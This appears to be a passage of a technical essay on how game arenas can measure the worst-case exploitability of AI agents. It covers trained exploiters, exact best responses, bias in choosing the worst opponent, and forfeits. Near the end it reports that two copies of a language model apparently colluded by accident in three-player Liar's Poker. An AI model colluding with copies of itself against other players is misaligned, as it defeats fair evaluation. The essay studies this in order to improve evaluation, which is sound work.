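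A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule that rotates its opponents, seats and roles. Its rating changes, but the reference agents keep the ratings they earned in the competition. Two agents tested a year apart therefore face the same opponents in the same proportions, and clones of other new submissions can't affect either result.

This stability also lets developers tune their agents to the pool, because they can run the tournament offline as often as they like, with the same match order and random seeds each time. *MINDGAMES* reports that one team's trained agents learned to counter the particular Colonel Blotto allocations they had met, and that many agents in the competition seemed to learn to exploit specific opponents. With a public pool of three, an agent could earn a high rating this way without getting better against other opponents.

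The selection rule, which favours high ratings and few errors, also narrows the pool. *MINDGAMES* compared the text of the small-model agents' replies in Colonel Blotto and found that the top three agents were very similar, while the two ranked below them were substantially different. Only the top three are in the reference set. Similar text doesn't prove similar strategy, and one of the excluded agents lost nearly all its games through invalid moves. But the rule would also exclude a specialist with a low rating, even if it beat the leader heavily.

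The schedule is too short to measure a bad match-up precisely. In Colonel Blotto, the new agent plays ten games against each reference agent. If its true win rate against one of them is 50%, its recorded rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. For Secret Mafia, the organisers warn that a rating from so few opponents is only a local estimate, because they think a live pool needs more than 15 active agents for stable ratings.

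The set of opponents is useful for tracking progress on ordinary play and has lower error rates than the live competition, but it is poorly suited to finding weaknesses. An arena could correct this by adding a second group of opponents, chosen because they beat a highly rated player, regardless of their own ratings.

### How often to change the pool

A frozen pool of opponents makes scores comparable over time, while a growing pool includes new strategies. An arena can get both benefits by using two separate groups. A fixed core of opponents would determine the rating, and a changing group of exploiters and held-out opponents would test for weaknesses. Exploiters should not count towards the rating, because each one lowers its target's score but not the scores of other agents that are equally exploitable.

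The core can stay the same for a whole competition cycle. When the operator replaces part of it, they can connect the old and new ratings by keeping some of the old opponents and having a few old agents play the new ones. This takes fewer games than a full tournament, but in a pool of Kaggle's size, one new opponent would still need 1,560 games to play each of the 39 models 40 times.

An arena should search for a new exploiter whenever a new version reaches the top, rather than at a fixed date. After KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack, the original exploiter stopped winning, but a retrained one still won nearly half of its games. In an arena with only the original exploiter, KataGo's weakness would have appeared fixed. Old exploiters are still worth running because they show whether a repaired weakness has come back.

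### Who should supply exploiters

Developers have the best access to their own agents, including the weights and unlimited games, so they can find weaknesses easily. But they have little reason to publish a damaging result or to keep searching after a few failed attempts. Rivals want to find weaknesses in a leader, but they may prefer to save a successful exploiter for an important match. The arena's operator can be more neutral, unless it also makes one of the models, as Google does at Kaggle Game Arena.

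Outside researchers found most of the weaknesses described earlier, usually because the developers helped or the agent was openly available. An arena could make this easier by offering free games against a fixed version of each leading agent and publishing game records. It could also pay for any exploiter that beats its target by a set margin in new games that the operator runs.

With a reward of this kind, people will look first where success is easiest, so agents that are popular, cheap to play or open source will collect more known exploiters than the rest. To compare agents fairly, the operator would also have to fund an equally large search for exploiters of each leading agent, with the same access and the same number of training games.

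## How to measure and report the worst case

Once an arena has suitable opponents, it needs a way to turn their results into a worst-case figure for each agent. The simplest figure is within-pool exploitability, which requires no new games but misses any weakness that no pool member exploits. Training an adversary against the agent can reveal more of these weaknesses. If the game is small enough, a computer can calculate an exact best response, which gives the agent's true exploitability.

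An agent's results against pool members and trained adversaries give only lower bounds on its exploitability, because a best response wins at least as much as any of these opponents. A trained adversary may do worse than the best opponent in the pool, so an arena should report the agent's result against whichever wins more.

### How much of a weakness training finds

When an agent's strategy is fixed, an adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) built an exploiter that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Like Local Best Response, it uses the target's strategy to estimate the target's hidden cards, but it learns to judge positions instead of relying on a formula designed for poker.

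They first tested the exploiter in Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, both small enough to calculate a best response exactly. It won between 86% and nearly 100% of what a best response would have won. They then tested it in a much larger game, no-limit poker with few bet sizes, against three crude strategies whose exploitability they could calculate directly. The table gives winnings in big blinds, added over the two seats.

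| Target | Best response | Learned exploiter | Local Best Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local Best Response found almost all of the exploitability of a player who always calls, because its formula assumes exactly that behaviour. It missed about a third of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, because it doesn't look far enough ahead. The other exploiter missed about a third against the player who always calls and very little against the random one. An arena should therefore run more than one kind of exploiter.

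Matches against strong opponents can understate how exploitable an agent is, so measuring the worst case requires an opponent built to exploit it. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium program with an agent that was slightly more exploitable than random play. The program won only 30% of what a best response could have won.

### The best-response study in Liar's Poker

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a private hand of digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The other players can raise the bid or challenge it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play on a reduced version with three-digit hands using only the digits 1 to 3. They tested Solly against language models and against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, then trained exploiters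 against fixed copies of it. The table gives the two-player results with standard errors.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +$19 ± 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | +$9 ± 3 |
| Expert humans | 100 | −$4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −$12 ± 3 |

Without the exploiter, Solly's worst result would have been a $4 loss to the humans, well within sampling error. The exploiter won $12 per 100 hands, out of a possible $100.

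Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat, each for a million steps. They also tried a network with hidden layers four times as large, but it won no more than the smaller one, so network size probably didn't limit the result. Another training method might have done better, and they describe their figures as lower bounds.

In the three-player game, one exploiter played against two copies of Solly. It won about 1.0 of a possible 2 units per round against a very early version, but only about 0.25 against later ones. The 0.25 figure is more convincing because the same method had found large weaknesses in the early version.

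### What a failed search shows

Timbers and colleagues also trained their exploiter against a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games. The exploiter learned to beat a version trained for 50,000 steps but found no way to beat versions trained for 100,000 or more. Those versions could still be beaten, since the program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the exploiter never won a game against them, so it had no successes to learn from.

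Training runs can also miss a weakness by chance. If each run has a 25% chance of finding a particular weakness, three runs will all miss it 42% of the time, and ten will all miss it 6% of the time.

A report that no exploit was found means little unless the arena describes the search. Readers need to know how the exploiter was trained, the number of runs, the games and computing time per run, and what the exploiter could observe about its target. The operator should also run the same method on an agent with a known weakness. If the exploiter can't beat that agent, its failure against the leader is no evidence that the leader is robust.

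The effort needed to find an exploit is also informative. A strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but its weakness is much harder to find. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs. In their Go experiments, the exploiter learned to beat its target however much the target searched, but took significantly longer when the target searched more.

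### Exact best responses in small games

In a small game, calculating an exact best response is much faster than training an approximate one. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues computed a best response to a strategy stored as a table in 30 millionths of a second, while approximating one by learning took 150 seconds.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) calculated exact best responses to programs that had done well in tournaments. A language model had written and repeatedly revised the programs' search procedures, which choose moves by simulating possible continuations. In each of four groups of games, more than 400 games in total, the new procedures had a higher average rating than 15 established methods.

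Exploitability had played no part in the programs' development. To measure it, the researchers ran each program's search 20 times in every situation a player could tell apart from others. They averaged the results into a table of move probabilities and computed the best response to that table. The figures below are in each game's own units and are for 1,000 simulations per search.

| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
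|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| New search procedure | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| New procedure with game-specific modules | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR, 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

A figure of 0.952 means little without reference points such as random play and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm for approximating an equilibrium. The new search procedure was less exploitable than standard search, though barely so in Liar's Dice, and in Leduc poker it was still ten times as exploitable as CFR.

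One of the game-specific modules guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its moves. This worked against the opponents used in development, but it gave no clear protection against a best response, which can choose moves that make the guesses wrong. Averaged over all the tests, the module lowered exploitability by 0.008 in Kuhn poker but raised it by 0.059 in Leduc poker and 0.021 in Liar's Dice. Reporting only the average result against the development opponents would have made the module look like an improvement.

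Li and colleagues put the limit of their exact method at about 100,000 situations. For language models, the number of replies needed may be a tighter limit. Collecting 20 replies in every situation would take 240 calls for Kuhn poker, about 18,700 for Leduc poker and about 490,000 for Liar's Dice.

Even 20 replies may be too few if each reply gives only one move. Suppose a win at matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a model plays perfectly by choosing heads half the time. In 20 replies, it will typically choose one side 11 or 12 times. A best response to those frequencies appears to win 0.18 per round on average, although no opponent can beat the model on average. The best-response calculation is exact, but the frequencies only estimate the model's strategy. The programs that Li and colleagues tested produce a full set of move probabilities in every search, which reduces this error.

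### Why the worst recorded result is too high

A similar error occurs when an arena looks for the opponent with the best record against an agent. Suppose an agent plays 50 games against each of 20 opponents, and every game is a fair coin flip. Some opponents will win more than half of their games by luck. The standard deviation of each loss rate is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points, and the highest of 20 such rates is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

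expected worst loss rate ≈ 50% + 1.87 × 7.1% ≈ 63%

The agent therefore appears to have a serious weakness that doesn't exist. With 38 opponents and 40 games against each, as in a full chess tournament at Kaggle's current pool size, the figure would be about 67%. With 20 opponents and 500 games each, it would fall to 54%.

In one set of rock-paper-scissors tests, Lanctot and colleagues measured a within-pool exploitability of 9.31 points per match for uniform random play, instead of zero. They attribute the difference partly to taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

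The remedy is to choose the adversary using half of the games and score it on the other half. In the coin-flip example, the chosen adversary's luck in the first half doesn't carry over, so the expected loss rate in the second half is 50%. Foster used this method to estimate what an opponent could gain in matching pennies.

Using half the games to pick the worst opponent and the other half to measure the agent's loss rate against it can make the estimate too low. Suppose one of the 20 opponents beats the agent 70% of the time and the others are even with it. With 25 games per opponent in the first half, the arena picks the strongest opponent only slightly more than half the time, so the loss rate in the second half averages about 61% instead of 70%. The estimate is still acceptable as a lower bound because it is not too high on average.

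An arena can avoid some of this loss by using all existing results to choose the most dangerous opponent, then scheduling, say, 400 new games against it. If the agent loses 70% of those, the 95% lower confidence bound on its true loss rate is about 66%.

An operator that trains eight exploiters and keeps the best, or keeps the best saved version of one exploiter, should also score its choice on new games. Dewey and colleagues avoided picking a lucky version by averaging each exploiter's last ten evaluations of 1,000 rounds each.

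A lower bound near zero does not prove that an agent is safe. When Claude Haiku 5.5 had access to random numbers, the opponent in Foster's split-sample test gained nothing measurable. But Foster also calculated a range of 0% to 14.3% for how much an opponent could gain if it knew the model's exact choice probabilities. For GPT-6 Luna, the range was 0% to 18.5%. Foster could calculate the upper limits because each player had only two actions.

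Playing more games improves an estimate only if the games can turn out differently. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three small open-weight models at temperature 0, at which a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The models repeated almost the same game from each seat when the game had no element of chance and the opponent always played the same way. A thousand such games may provide no more information than two, even if the calculated confidence interval is narrow.

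### A sample report

The table shows a possible worst-case report for the four-agent pool. In this example, players swap seats, a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and each result comes from enough new games to make sampling error negligible. The value of the game is then 0.5, so the lower bound on an agent's exploitability is 0.5 minus its lowest average score against any opponent.

| Agent | Average score | Worst opponent | Lower bound on exploitability | Adversary type | Access | Training budget |
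|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.0% | X | 0.45 | Pool member | Ordinary games | None |
| B | 53.3% | A | 0.30 | Pool member | Ordinary games | None |
| C | 53.3% | A | 0.30 | Pool member | Ordinary games | None |
| X | 38.3% | B and C | 0.40 | Pool member | Ordinary games | None |

A ranks first by average and last by worst case. But the last three columns show that nobody has trained an exploiter yet, so the table doesn't establish that B is safer. Suppose the operator trains an exploiter against B for 10,000 games, and the exploiter then wins 97% of new games. B's lower bound rises to 0.47, its adversary type becomes "trained exploiter" and its training budget becomes "10,000 games". B now looks worse than A, but a fair comparison requires an equal search for weaknesses in A.

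The report should also state the agent's settings. In 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, Kingston and colleagues could test whether the model's action depended on the situation. At temperature 0, it never did in 16 of them, but at temperature 0.2 that number fell to 5. An earlier version of the prompt also gave very different results for two of the models. Thinking time also matters. In Li and colleagues' tests, the exploitability of standard search in Leduc poker fell from 2.11 with 20 simulations to 1.52 with 1,000. A worst-case figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, temperature, memory, set of tools and thinking budget.

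Distance from an equilibrium strategy is an inadequate substitute for exploitability. A game can have several equilibria, so an agent may differ greatly from the reference equilibrium and still be unexploitable. Kingston and colleagues measured such distances and warn against treating them as a loss of value.

Most parts of this format have precedents:

- Lanctot and colleagues publish average results and within-pool exploitability side by side.
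- Dewey and colleagues state how long their exploiters trained and what networks they used.
- Foster scores adversaries on separate data and gives confidence intervals.
- *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exploiter's success rate separately for each side of a game, over three training runs.
- Kingston and colleagues withhold a score when the data can't support it, and state the reason.

Combining these parts in one table, with separate columns for access and training budget, is a proposal and not an established standard.

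### Agents that adapt during play

An agent that learns during a match still has a well-defined exploitability if it starts every match in the same state. Its strategy then includes its rule for learning from earlier rounds, and a best response can exploit that rule. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent could lose a few rounds on purpose to teach the agent a false pattern, then break the pattern to win more rounds than it lost.

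The measured loss per round depends on the length of the match. Suppose an exploiter wins 1 point in each of the first 100 rounds, after which the agent adapts and breaks even. The agent loses an average of 1 point per round in a match of 100 rounds but only 0.1 in a match of 1,000. The report should therefore state the match length and show how the losses change during the match.

If the agent remembers earlier matches, training an exploiter against it changes the agent. The operator can reset the agent before each match, or leave its memory on and report the results in the order of play. Results from one setup may not apply to the other. When Kingston and colleagues gave models a summary or record of earlier hands at temperature 0, the models repeated the same action less often in 9 of 13 testable comparisons. Prompt length alone might have caused part of that change.

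### Games with three or more players

With more than two players, an exploiter's gain may not equal the agent's loss, because some of the gain may come from a third player. In three-player Liar's Poker, the exploiter won 0.25 units per round from two copies of Solly, so each copy lost 0.125 on average.

Li and colleagues use a formula that extends to any number of players. It averages the gain that each player could make by changing strategy alone. If the average is zero, the strategies form an equilibrium, but several opponents acting together may still be able to exploit a player.

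In a simple three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who chooses differently from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two of them always make the same choice, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and pays 2 each time. It therefore loses an average of 1 per round even while following an equilibrium strategy.

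Opponents may coordinate without intending to. When Dewey and colleagues put Solly in a game with two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey's team thinks this was probably a subtle form of collusion. Both copies used the same predictable strategy, so one copy's bids revealed its hand to the other.

A report on a game with more than two players should state how many seats the adversaries control, whether they can coordinate, and who plays the remaining seats. It should also give the agent's loss rather than the adversaries' gain.

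### Games with shared interests

When players can gain by cooperating, the opponent that hurts the agent most may also hurt itself. In a bargaining game where both players get nothing without a deal, an opponent can reject every offer. Every agent then scores zero, so good and bad negotiators get the same worst-case score.

One possible baseline is the most that any strategy can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. For example, in one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 point, and no strategy can guarantee more, so the baseline is 1. An agent that always cooperates can end up with 0, which is 1 point below the baseline.

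A worst-case score alone would favour agents that never cooperate, even though two agents that always defect earn only 1 point each when they could have earned 3. The report should also give the agent's score with cooperative partners and its score against an exploiter trained to maximise the exploiter's own points, like the one in Trust-and-Split. That exploiter is more realistic than an opponent designed only to lower the agent's score.

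### Losses caused by invalid moves

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares a small language model before and after training on a board game. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by making illegal or unreadable moves. The trained model never forfeited, but it lost 84 of its 154 games in normal play.

A worst-case report should show how many losses were forfeits. Forfeits count as exploitation only if the opponent can cause them. An exploiter trained only to win might learn to steer an agent into positions where it often makes invalid moves. The agent would then forfeit more often against the exploiter than against ordinary opponents. If it forfeits at about the same rate against everyone, the agent is unreliable, but the exploiter isn't causing the forfeits.

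Excluding forfeited games can be misleading, because the remaining games may be the easiest ones for the model. It's better to report both the total loss rate and the forfeit rate.

Some exploits depend on how the software applies the rules. In the Go experiments of Timbers and colleagues, the exploiter won because the program ended games without capturing stones that were already lost. Human players would normally remove such stones before scoring, and the program would win, but the software left them on the board. The report should state the exact rules used and, where possible, whether the exploit still works under the usual rules.

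### Average and worst case as criteria

Worst-case figures can be too pessimistic, because an exploiter may need thousands of games against its target or full knowledge of the target's strategy, and most opponents will never have either. Ranking agents by exploitability alone can also favor passive play. In rock-paper-scissors, it would place random play above Greenberg, the program with the highest average score in the pool.

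The average has the opposite problem, as A's first place in the four-agent pool shows. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither measure is generally enough by itself. They calculate a combined score by subtracting within-pool exploitability from the average result. By this score, Phasenbott falls from third to seventh among the 43 programs. The score weights both numbers equally, but they note that other weights could suit other purposes.

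The right weights depend on how often an agent will face an opponent that can exploit it. Suppose a user expects a share *q* of games to be against the agent's worst known opponent and the rest to be against the usual mix. The expected scores of A and B are

A: 55.0% × (1 − *q*) + 5% × *q*

B: 53.3% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*

The two are equal when *q* is 10%. A is better below that and B is better above it. A user can calculate this only if the arena publishes both the average and the worst result.
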